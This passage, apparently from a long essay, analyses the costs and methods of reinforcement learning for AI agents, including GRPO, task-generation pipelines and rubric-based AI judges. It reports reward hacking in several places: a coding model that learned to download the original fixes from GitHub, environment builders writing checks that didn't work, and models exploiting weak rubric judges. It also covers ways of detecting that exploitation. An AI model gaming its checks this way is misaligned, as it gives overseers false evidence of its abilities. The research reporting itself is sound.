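Measured costs are even lower for smaller models. In *ThunderSync*, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used eight Nvidia B200 processors to train a 27-billion-parameter model to repair software. A round of 256 attempts, including the update to the model, took about 22 minutes with the ordinary method. If a processor rents for $5 an hour, the round costs about $15, or 6 cents per attempt. Leading developers train much larger models on longer attempts, so 6 cents is closer to a minimum than to a typical cost.

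Each attempt also needs its own running copy of the environment. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of running 128 copies for 240 hours, each with two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Commercial hosting would cost $7,078, while their own system would cost $3,362 on ordinary cloud machines and $673 on spare ones, which the cloud company can take back at short notice. That works out to between 2 and 23 cents an hour per copy, which is negligible for a $7.50 attempt but not for a 6-cent one.

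Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, so a developer can rerun an old task for much less each year. But if attempts at the newest tasks keep growing fivefold a year, that growth will cancel much of the saving.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Developers also pay for idle processors. In synchronous training, they start a batch of attempts, wait for all of them to finish, score them, and only then update the model. Attempts vary greatly in length. One attempt at the leap-year bug may go straight to the faulty function, while another rewrites half the calendar code and runs every test after each edit. In measurements from *Heddle* (2026), the slowest agent attempt took more than four times as long as the median. At that ratio, if the median attempt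 takes 10 minutes, half of the attempts finish by minute 10, but the batch takes over 40 minutes.

Adding processors doesn't speed up a long attempt much, because the model writes tokens one at a time and has to wait for the result of each command. *BatchGen* (2026) reports that the last few outputs in a batch took 30% to 80% of the generation time. During that time, there was on average at most one unfinished output for every two processors. Kang and colleagues updated the model on separate processors, which sat idle for 49.5% of each round. They cite another measurement as high as 81%.

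Cancelling slow attempts would keep the processors busy, but *DORA* (2026) calls these attempts indispensable because they provide rich learning signals. Many long attempts include a mistake and a recovery from it, and developers want agents to learn how to recover.

Asynchronous training avoids the wait by running attempts and updating the model at the same time. One set of processors keeps producing attempts while another updates the model as soon as enough attempts have finished. Slow attempts join a later batch. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, this made training rounds 1.6 to 1.9 times faster. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports a roughly twofold speed-up with a version in which the same processors switch between the two jobs, so smaller teams don't need a second set.

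The drawback is that the model may change several times while a slow attempt is under way. The finished attempt then partly reflects an older version of the model, much as old comparisons do in RLHF. Short attempts also finish first, so they can be overrepresented in the early batches, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *WAR*. In the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the language model's developers describe their precautions. They build up a stock of attempts before the first update, which gives long ones time to finish, and they train only on the parts of an attempt that are recent enough. They also filter out attempts that failed because a container crashed, since a score of 0 would penalise the model for an equipment fault.

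Kang and colleagues found a way to save the time without using old attempts. Most of the work in an update is calculating how each parameter affects the probability of the steps in an attempt. This calculation doesn't depend on how the other attempts turned out, so their program starts it as soon as an attempt is scored. When the last score arrives, the program only has to weight the results and add them up. Their model reached a given score on SWE-bench Verified after 121 processor-hours, versus 234 with synchronous training. With equal computing budgets, it also scored 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points higher than models trained asynchronously, which suggests that training on old attempts does some harm.

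Xu and colleagues also kept synchronous training but produced the attempts 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. When processors have spare capacity, their system predicts the next few words from earlier attempts, which often contain the same code, and the model checks several predictions at once.

Better scheduling therefore cuts the cost of training roughly in half. The pass rate can change it far more.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

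DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many developers now use for agents. The model makes several attempts at one task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score, $r_i$, with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is that average, and the standard deviation $s$ measures how widely the group's scores spread. The result, $A_i$, is the attempt's advantage. Training makes an attempt's steps more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, its advantage is $\sqrt{63}$, or about 7.9, while each failure gets about −0.13. If all 64 fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the group gives no training signal.

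The method works very well when successes are common enough. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, on problems with checkable answers, without any human examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided reward models for these problems because it had found that they led to reward hacking in large training runs.

How often a group is useful follows from two simple cases. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and all succeed with probability $p^n$. In every other case the group contains both outcomes, so

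$$P(\text{both outcomes}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The last column of the table divides the $480 cost of a group of 64 by this probability.

| Pass rate | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 16 | Useful groups of 64 | Cost per useful group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% | $7,700 |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% | $660 |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% | $500 |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | $480 |
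| 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% | $1,010 |

Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but they don't lower the average cost of a success. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a model needs a thousand attempts on average to succeed once, which costs $7,500 however the developer groups them. At a pass rate of 2%, the average cost is $375.

Long tasks tend to have low pass rates because mistakes accumulate. If a job needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the job in only 0.08% of attempts. That rises to 1.2% at 80% per step and 12% at 90%. Improving each step from 70% to 80% therefore cuts the cost of a useful group from about $9,600 to about $920. This calculation is too pessimistic because real agents can often correct a mistake, but the cost still falls steeply as the model improves.

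The cost of a signal from a long task depends partly on how capable the model already is. Weak models made these signals expensive, and expensive signals also kept models weak. Better pretraining, or examples for the model to imitate, can make the same task much cheaper to learn from. Comparisons don't require the model to succeed first, because a rater can usually choose between two bad replies.

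Researchers have also found ways to waste fewer attempts. Peng and colleagues adaptively choose attempts to form groups that balance successes and failures. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, didn't use groups. Their model made one attempt at a time, and the algorithm compared the result with the model's past results on that task, so no attempt had to wait for others. They tested this on models of 2 and 4 billion parameters and measured success only on the training tasks. With either method, a failure at a task the model has never solved still carries no information about how to solve it.

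### One bit per attempt

Even when some attempts succeed, a single score at the end gives very little information for the amount of computing used. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made this argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

In pretraining, the model can learn from every token. Ord estimates that a token carries at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model can predict much of the text. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit and arrives only when the attempt ends. For a reasoning problem that takes 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an agent task that takes a person about an hour and a half needs a million tokens per attempt. Training on such tasks would then provide roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining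 does.

A score carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At other pass rates, the average information is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail result provides at most 0.14 bits of information on average when the pass rate is 2%, and 0.011 bits when it is 0.1%. A $480 group of 64 attempts with a 2% pass rate therefore provides at most about 9 bits.

A comparison of two short replies carries at most one bit of information, as does the score for a million-token attempt. But the two replies total only about 400 tokens, so the comparison can provide 2,500 times as much information per token the model writes.

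Ord acknowledges several reasons why this argument might matter less than it seems. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. A grader can also give partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Bits also differ in value, because it is nearly always worth knowing whether a repair works but rarely worth knowing the exact wording of a hasty website comment. OpenAI's book study supports this last point, since an hour of comparisons eventually improved the model more than an hour of written summaries, even though the summaries contain far more bits.

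Ord thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded because it makes models very good at the skills they practise, though it improves other skills less than pretraining did. If so, training on software repair will do little to improve legal research, and developers will have to buy long tasks for each kind of work.

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much a model can learn from final outcomes alone. They trained Qwen3-14B, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter model, on AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps and about a hundred users. The agent wrote and ran short programs to carry out each request, often over dozens of turns. It scored 1 if it passed every test at the end and 0 otherwise.

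Earlier researchers had usually made at most 8 attempts per task, and some had dropped the hardest tasks because training on them seemed to do harm. Pu and colleagues thought that these tasks simply needed more attempts. At a pass rate of 5%, only 34% of groups of 8 contain both outcomes, compared with 81% of groups of 32. Their method, called CANOPY, therefore uses groups of 32 and keeps the hardest tasks. It also has three safeguards against training the model into narrow habits:

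- each batch of attempts serves for only one update
- a penalty keeps the model close to its starting version
- every token the agent writes has equal weight, so the steps of a long attempt count as much as those of a short one

The model's pass rate on the standard test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. It reached 83.2% when the researchers allowed more turns and longer attempts. They then retrained the model several times, with one change each time:

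| Change to CANOPY | Effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| Use each batch for two updates | −17.4 points |
| Make 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 points |
| Remove the penalty for drift | −7.0 points |
| Drop the hardest tasks | −6.0 points |
| Give less weight to each step of a long attempt | −5.4 points |
| Give partial credit for tests passed | −1.8 points |

Partial credit, the usual remedy for sparse reward, didn't help. With only one run for each change, a difference of 1.8 points may be due to chance. The difference between group sizes is large, but the model trained on groups of 8 also had a quarter as much practice, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from group size and how much from practice.

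Training ran for 90 rounds, with 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks per round, for a total of 259,200 attempts. Their scores contain at most 259,200 bits, or about 32 kilobytes, yet training on them more than tripled the pass rate. This is good evidence that a few well-chosen bits can greatly improve a model.

Before training, though, the model could already solve 58.9% of the test tasks when given four attempts at each and the more generous limits. Groups in which every attempt failed disappeared from training within about ten rounds. By contrast, a task with a pass rate of 0.1% would need about 1,600 attempts for an 80% chance of one success, which would cost about $12,000 at $7.50 per attempt.

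The approach also worked on software repair, raising a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%. Pu and colleagues used groups of 16 for this task because each attempt cost more. They scored attempts as pass or fail, except that they gave −0.2 to those that produced no repair to test.

### Dividing the credit among steps

A final score doesn't show which steps led to it. Suppose an attempt at the leap-year bug runs to 200 steps. The agent finds the faulty function, reproduces the crash and writes a sound repair, then accidentally deletes a file the program needs. The attempt fails, and GRPO makes all 200 steps less probable, including the good ones. Over many attempts such errors tend to average out, because useful steps occur more often in successes than in failures. But the more irrelevant steps an attempt contains, the more attempts this averaging takes.

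Marking each step as good or bad is hard because a step's value depends on what comes later. In *BranPO*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching for several facts in turn. They stopped attempts just before the final answer and ran 32 new continuations from that point. The chance of at least one correct answer was 10% to 25% higher than with a single try. So some attempts that looked like failures could still succeed, and a judge who had marked down their earlier steps would have been wrong.

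One approach rewards individual steps. GiGPO finds points where several attempts reached the same situation, then compares what the agent did next. Peng and colleagues instead use a rubric to score how well an agent checks its own work along the way. Their 35-billion-parameter model, trained with this reward, solved 69.7% of SWE-bench Verified. They had also trained it on successful examples and on the productive parts of failed attempts, so the rubric accounts for only part of the result.

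Branching methods restart an attempt from an earlier point. BranPO, by Zhao and colleagues, starts near the end of a finished attempt and works backwards on harder tasks. If the attempt failed, the program looks for a continuation that succeeds, and if it succeeded, for one that fails. The two attempts are identical up to the branch, so training can concentrate on the steps after it. In the leap-year example, the agent might restart just before it deleted the file, and training would then put less of the penalty on the 199 good steps.

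Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and on a set of hard search questions. The search scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the answers match the correct ones.

| Test and model | Final outcome only (GRPO) | Step-level rewards (GiGPO) | Three earlier branching methods | BranPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% | 90.8% | not in this comparison | 93.6% |
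| Hard search, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | not in this comparison | 51.4 to 52.9 | 55.6 |
| Hard search, Qwen3-4B | 57.2 | not in this comparison | 52.1 to 54.9 | 59.8 |

On ALFWorld, step-level rewards added 13 points and branching added another 3. On hard search questions, the earlier branching methods were mostly no better than using the final outcome alone, while BranPO gained about 3 points. Zhao and colleagues think the earlier methods wasted computation on branches that all succeeded or all failed, which is the same problem as uninformative groups.

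The large gain on ALFWorld may not carry over to software. An agent doing chores in a small simulated house often returns to the same situation, which suits GiGPO. Two attempts to repair a program soon differ in their edits and open files. Larger groups might also have reduced GRPO's disadvantage on ALFWorld, as they did on AppWorld. Finer credit helps in some environments, but Pu and colleagues' results show that running more attempts can sometimes bring a similar benefit.

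Neither approach can reward a step that the model never takes. If no attempt sets the program's clock to 29 February, dividing the credit more precisely won't teach the model to do it. *SERO* (Rong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by returning the environment to a point the model reached and letting an oracle, which may have information hidden from the model, continue from there. The model then learns to imitate the oracle's steps, with less weight on steps that follow actions it would be unlikely to take itself. On ALFWorld, imitating the whole continuation worked better than imitating only its first step.

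Branching requires an environment that can return to a saved point and an oracle that can do the task. The original programmer's fix for the leap-year bug would be only part of an oracle, because it contains the final code but none of the searching and testing that led to it. Much of the expense also remains. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that producing attempts is still expensive when tasks are extremely long.

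### What $1 million buys

A fixed budget makes it easier to weigh the cost of comparisons against the cost of tasks. Here each comparison costs $1 to $10, in line with current prices. The budget also covers 60 petaflop/s-days of computing for RLHF training, as much as OpenAI used for the largest InstructGPT. If a processor sustains 0.4 petaflop/s and rents for $5 an hour, that computing costs $18,000.

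For tasks, the budget assumes five training runs with 64 attempts each. The high-cost version assumes a $2,000 task and $7.50 per attempt, and the low-cost version a $200 task and $1 per attempt. Both assume a constant 2% pass rate, although in practice it should rise during training. The budget excludes staff and environment hosting.

| | Comparisons | Tasks, high cost | Tasks, low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
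| Purchase price | $1 to $10 each | $2,000 each | $200 each |
| Computing | $18,000 in total | $2,400 per task | $320 per task |
| Number bought for $1 million | 98,000 to 982,000 | 227 | 1,920 |
| Attempts scored | none | 73,000 | 615,000 |
| Groups with both outcomes | none | 820 | 7,000 |

The developer gets between about 50 and 4,300 times as many comparisons as tasks. This ratio exaggerates the difference in useful training signals, because one task yields 320 scores. But most of those scores are failures, and a group of 64 attempts provides a single training signal about one task. There are still at least 14 times as many comparisons as useful groups.

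With a pass rate of 0.1%, the high-cost budget would yield only about 70 useful groups instead of 820. The comparison budget hardly depends on the model's ability, although a better model eventually needs harder prompts and more expensive raters.

Computing takes up more than half of both task budgets. If the tasks were free, $1 million would cover 417 tasks instead of 227 at the high cost, and 3,125 instead of 1,920 at the low one. To get many more useful lessons for the same money, a developer would also need cheaper attempts or a model that succeeds more often.

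## Bringing down the cost of scored tasks

Developers first used verifiable rewards on a large scale in mathematics and programming, where they had almost nothing to build. A program can score a mathematics problem by comparing the model's answer with the known one, and a few tests can score a short programming exercise. The model can do the work entirely in text, without a repository or an operating system. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also say the method succeeded in these subjects because a final answer or a test suite settles whether the work is correct.

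OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning and improved most in mathematics, science and programming. Two months later, the Tülu 3 project gave the approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The project trained on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025.

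In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed that training had already improved models at chat, mathematics and web navigation, while software engineering lacked suitable environments. The training portion of SWE-bench contained about 19,000 real fixes, but none came with a working copy of the program. A model could therefore imitate those fixes but couldn't test its own.

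Verifiable rewards spread earlier to some kinds of task than others, largely because builders had to recreate less of the setting. Programmers had already written tests for their repositories. A terminal task needs a prepared computer and a script that inspects the files the agent leaves behind. For tasks that use websites and office programs, the builder first has to make copies of them. The order isn't strict, since researchers trained some web agents before most repository agents.

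### From a code change to a task

Pan and colleagues released SWE-Gym in December 2024. They extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 repositories, but built working environments for only 11 of the repositories, which yielded 2,438 finished tasks. Finding the right version of every library took about 200 hours of manual work, or about five minutes per finished task. At that rate, all the candidates would have taken more than 5,000 hours.

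Later pipelines hand this work to language models. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, describe one that produced OpenSWE, a public collection of Python tasks released in March 2026:

1. A program collects code changes from GitHub, a site that hosts public repositories. It keeps those that come with a written description of the problem and alter more than the tests.
2. A model reads the repository's documentation to find out how to install and test the program.
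3. A second model writes the recipe for the container.
4. A third writes a script that runs the tests relevant to the problem, and adds tests where the original ones miss a case.
5. A program runs the script on the broken code, where the tests must fail, and on the fixed code, where they must pass.
6. Another model reads the results. If the task passed, it looks for shortcuts, such as a script that always reports success. If the task failed, it sends a diagnosis to the model responsible, which tries again.
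7. A model attempts each finished task four times, and the researchers keep the successful attempts at tasks it solved once or twice.

For the leap-year bug, step 5 would catch a container with its clock set to the wrong date, but it wouldn't catch every fault. One task's description asked for a check of a full identifier, while its tests accepted the first seven characters. Another description named the file and the exact text to change, which left nothing to work out. The last step is meant to remove misleading or overly easy tasks like these.

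The pipeline processed about 572,000 code changes in two weeks on 64 machines and produced 45,320 environments. That cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment. Sampling the attempts and selecting among them cost another $576,000 and left about 9,000 environments. The total comes to $163 per remaining environment, not far below the $200 at which hand-built tasks start. This somewhat overstates the cost of each environment, since the money also paid for 13,000 successful attempts that a model could imitate.

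### Breaking working code

Tasks are far cheaper to build when the builder starts with a working program and breaks it. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had a model install the current version of each repository and run its tests, and a person spent about eight minutes checking each set-up. They then damaged the code in several ways and kept a bug only if it made a passing test fail. For instance, a random edit to a booking program might delete the line that handles 29 February. For many bugs, a model also wrote a report like one a user might file.

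One container serves hundreds of these tasks, which spreads its cost in the same way as a copied office program does.

| Collection | Date | Tasks | Repositories | Cost of building | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | 2,438 | 11 | About 200 hours of work | 5 minutes of work |
| SWE-smith | 2025 | 50,137 | 128 | $1,360 and 20 hours of work | $0.03 plus labour |
| OpenSWE | March 2026 | 45,320 | 12,800 | $891,000 | $20 |

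OpenSWE costs more than SWE-smith, but it has real bugs and a hundred times as many repositories. It is less clear whether the bugs need to be real. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of bug separately and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 9.2% of the problems after training on reversed versions of real fixes, 8.8% after training on functions a model had rewritten from their descriptions, and 8.6% after training on random edits. These three results are too close to rank. The model solved fewer problems, 5.7%, after training on bugs that a model had inserted on request, perhaps because those bugs tended to be small.

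In all three projects, a stronger teacher model attempted the tasks, and a weaker model learned to imitate the attempts that passed the tests. SWE-Gym raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6% with 491 successful attempts. With 5,016 attempts from SWE-smith, a similar model gained 33.4 points to reach 40.2%, and one trained on OpenSWE reached 62.4%. The projects used different base models and teachers, so the scores don't reflect the quality of the tasks alone. Fu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same models on OpenSWE and on SWE-rebench, an earlier collection with fewer tasks. With SWE-rebench, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 50.2%, about 12 points lower than with OpenSWE, but a 72-billion-parameter model scored less than 3 points lower.

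By 2025, attempts could cost far more than tasks. Yang and colleagues collected 17,906 attempts with a limit of $2 each, so they may have spent up to $36,000 on attempts, compared with $1,360 on tasks. Pan and colleagues had also run short of computing power before they ran short of tasks.

### Larger collections and their results

Alibaba's Qwen team combined the two approaches for a coding model with 80 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), just inserting bugs into existing environments produced about 800,000 tasks in at least nine programming languages. The models that built new environments sometimes took shortcuts and wrote checks that didn't work, so the team trained a model specifically to build environments and used another to remove ambiguous tasks and mismatched tests. It also estimated pass rates and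 dropped tasks that were too easy or failed for uninformative reasons.

Qwen3-Coder-Next solved about 71% of SWE-bench Verified. On Aider, a test of code editing in several languages, it scored 66.2%, compared with 52.9% for Qwen3-Next, a general model with the same pretrained base. The improvement can't be attributed to the new tasks alone, because the team also trained the model on trillions of extra tokens of code and text. During reinforcement learning, its average attempt at a software repair grew from 50 turns to 130. The builders had removed the original fixes from the container, but the model learned to download them from GitHub, so the team blocked the commands involved.

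In August 2026, Li, Shi and colleagues generated 37,484 terminal tasks for about five cents each (*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, 2026). They began with 639 existing tasks. In each round, a model lengthened a task's solution, updated the tests, and then rewrote the instruction. A program ran the solution in a fresh container, and tasks that passed became the starting points for the next round. In a three-round trial, 74% of candidates passed when the model wrote the solution first, compared with 55% when it wrote the instruction first.

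Over fifteen rounds, the median solution grew from 67 to 374 lines. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given four attempts, solved 90% of a sample of tasks from the first round and 2.5% of a sample from the last round. A builder can therefore make harder tasks as the model improves, without buying new ones from experts.

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes about 40,000 tasks in browsers, office programs and professional software. The agent sees only screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard. In some tasks it has to ask a simulated user for missing information. The longest tasks consist of phases, and the program saves the computer's state at the end of each one. Builders can then check each phase separately and start the next from the saved state, but the agent still has to complete all the phases.

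The same idea extends to services with no public copy. In *ToolVerse*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave a model descriptions of sets of real software tools, and the model wrote a working imitation of each set, backed by a small database. More than 400 of these imitations passed automatic tests. The researchers kept a task only if a stronger model solved it at least once in eight tries.

*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on 21,538 coding, terminal and office tasks together, using only reinforcement learning. It reserved a fifth of the attempts at coding and terminal tasks for tasks the model had never solved, so that easier tasks wouldn't displace them.

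| Training tasks | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: terminal | Qwen3.5-27B | Terminal-Bench 2 | 41.2% | 49.4% |
| *Qwen-CUA*: browser and desktop | Qwen-CUA, compared with Qwen3.7 | OSWorld-Verified | 73.3% | 86.2% |
| *Qwen-CUA*: browser and desktop | Qwen-CUA, compared with Qwen3.7 | OSWorld 2.0, complete tasks | 2.5% | 18.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues: mixed | Qwen3.5-27B | Claw-Anything, office tasks | 12.0% | 64.6% |
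| Zhang and colleagues: mixed | Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 67.4% | 68.6% |

The gains are uneven. Zhang and colleagues' model improved greatly at office tasks but hardly at all at software repair. A newer base model, Qwen3.8-27B, did gain 8.8 points on SWE-bench Verified from the same method. Qwen-CUA's lead over Qwen3.7 comes only partly from training on automatic scores. The reinforcement stage of its last training round raised its score on separate test tasks from 73.4 to 77.0, and much of the remaining improvement presumably came from imitation and earlier rounds.

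The leading models are further ahead on software repair. Zhang and colleagues list Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The public collections show what cheap tasks can do, but Anthropic, which developed the model, doesn't publish its training tasks, so we can't tell from these collections how much the leading models depend on cheap tasks.

### More environments, more tasks or more attempts

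A developer with a fixed budget has to decide what to add. In October 2026, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, increased the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task one at a time, holding the other two at high values. They fitted each set of results with

$$L = L_\infty + K D^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the negative logarithm of the success rate, $D$ is the quantity they increased, and $L_\infty$ is the part of $L$ that no amount of $D$ removes. A larger $\alpha$ means that adding more helps more. Doubling $D$ multiplies the removable part by $2^{-\alpha}$. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with code, with rough prices for generating one more of each:

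| What the developer adds | $\alpha$ | Removable part cut by doubling | Price of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | $4.10 |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 17% | $0.18 |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% | $0.02 |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and type of work. With few environments, adding tasks barely helped. Variety in the underlying software mattered most. For software repair, training on 64 environments built from a single repository gave a success rate of 18.0% on unfamiliar repositories, while training on 64 built from eight gave 26.1%.

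He and colleagues calculate that new repositories or apps are the best purchase only if each costs less than about $40, and they suspect that a repository with working tests costs more than that. Fu and colleagues' construction budget comes to about $70 per repository, though each brought three or four tasks. When new software is too expensive, generating more tasks for existing environments gives more improvement per dollar than varying their tools and rules. Extra attempts gave the least improvement per dollar whether or not new software was too expensive. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 51.3% with the recommended mix, and 42.9% when nearly all of the same budget went on attempts.

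This seems to conflict with CANOPY, which did much worse with fewer attempts per task. But CANOPY had only 90 tasks in each round, some of them very hard, while He and colleagues had over 10,000. Extra attempts probably help more when a developer can't get more tasks, or when the tasks are very hard for the model.

He and colleagues also found that too much generated data hurts performance. It fell 5% below that of training on real data alone once generated environments outnumbered real ones by about 9 to 1. The same drop came at about 3 to 1 for tasks and 1.4 to 1 for attempts. They suggest the limits differ because a generated environment has to run as a program, which exposes many mistakes, while a generated attempt repeats the model's own habits. Li and colleagues used nearly 60 generated tasks for every original, far past the limit for tasks, and still improved their model. However,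 they compared it with the untrained version, so a model trained on an equal number of real tasks might have done better. He and colleagues tested models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the limits may be different for the much larger models that leading developers train.

### AI graders with written criteria

Much professional work has no test to run. For a report advising a city on a congestion charge, a developer can write a rubric and have a language model decide whether the report meets each criterion. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way of turning those decisions into a reward:

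$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

Here $s_k$ is the judge's score for criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. Suppose the rubric gives 0.4 for a figure on traffic speeds, 0.3 for discussing poorer drivers, and 0.3 for stating the hours of the charge. A report that meets the first two criteria scores 0.7. Partial scores make it less likely that every attempt at a task gets the same reward.

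A rubric costs much less when a model writes it. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that clinicians took 17.7 minutes per rubric, which costs $29.50 at $100 an hour, while a model wrote one for two cents. These rubrics were for testing medical software, not training agents, but writing them is much the same job.

Judging then costs money on every attempt. In *Autorubric* (2026), 5,586 decisions about single criteria in long research reports cost $130, or about 2.3 cents each. At about 14 criteria per report, judging one report costs 33 cents, and judging 64 attempts at one task would cost $21. Running a test suite costs far less. Specialised judging models can be cheaper. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three general language models cost between 16 and 182 times as much as one specialised model, although the cheap and expensive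 judges tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

Using a cheaper judge can spoil the training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Three leading models then checked the judges' decisions. Early in the medical training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

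The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They sometimes gave an answer credit for two required items when it mentioned only one, for a claim it only hinted at, or for being on roughly the right topic.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three leading models picked the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but picked the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were less relevant and much longer, losing 2.91 points for conciseness on a seven-point scale. They also lost 0.85 points for factual correctness, while gaining 1.07 for completeness.

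The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts that a good answer should mention is much easier than listing everything it might get wrong. An invented figure for traffic speeds would meet the criterion in the congestion charge rubric, just as it can satisfy a hurried human rater. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each experiment once and relied on AI models for the final verdict, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

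Researchers can at least watch for signs that a model is learning to exploit the judge that trains it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second, stronger judge from another model family to score the answers every 20 training steps. If one judge always gives higher scores, the gap between the two stays constant, but a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to exploit them.

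### What is still expensive

Generating a task has become much cheaper than making sure it is sound. In the last round of Li and colleagues' terminal tasks, the tests covered a median of 57% of the requirements in the instruction, up from 42% in the first round. A model could still ignore many of the requirements and pass. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, passed 7% of a sample of tasks from the last round, and unclear instructions could account for some of its failures.

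A programmer could check any one task conclusively by solving it blind. If each solution took two hours at $150 an hour, checking just 1% of the 37,484 tasks would cost about $112,000, while generating all of them cost less than $2,000.

Tasks without a clean test still need people. The Qwen-CUA team had people record themselves working in engineering design programs and in Blender, a 3D graphics program, because an agent is unlikely to discover the necessary skills from a score at the end. When experts disagree about what a good result is, someone has to decide what the rubric should reward.

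Cheap tasks don't help much when the result takes weeks to appear. A redesign of the booking program may pass every test today, but its value depends on whether it makes later changes easier. If developers had to wait four weeks before each attempt could be scored, CANOPY's 90 rounds of training would have taken nearly seven years. A developer can wait for many attempts at once, but each round starts from the model that the previous one produced. Asking an experienced programmer or an AI judge how good the redesign looks now is quicker, but it gives the developer an opinion instead of a measured result.

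## Judging how much the price difference explains

The four-step claim can be tested. If cheap ratings made models persuasive, training a model on people's reactions should make it more persuasive, and a model without that training should be much less persuasive. If models lagged on long tasks because those tasks were expensive to score, they should have become good at them as scoring got cheaper.

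### Training on changed opinions

The experiments at the UK's AI Security Institute, which measured changes in belief, are the largest test of whether people's reactions can make a model more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that 42,357 people in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times between December 2024 and May 2025. Each person answered three questions about a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, talked with a model for up to ten turns, and then answered the questions again. The control group talked with a model about something like cats or office work, and its average opinion afterwards serves as the baseline.

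People could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. When the researchers contacted participants a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers used 56,283 of the early conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicted from the conversation so far how persuasive the whole conversation would be. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. The persuading model's parameters didn't change, so the experiment tested picking the best of several replies, which is cruder than reinforcement learning.

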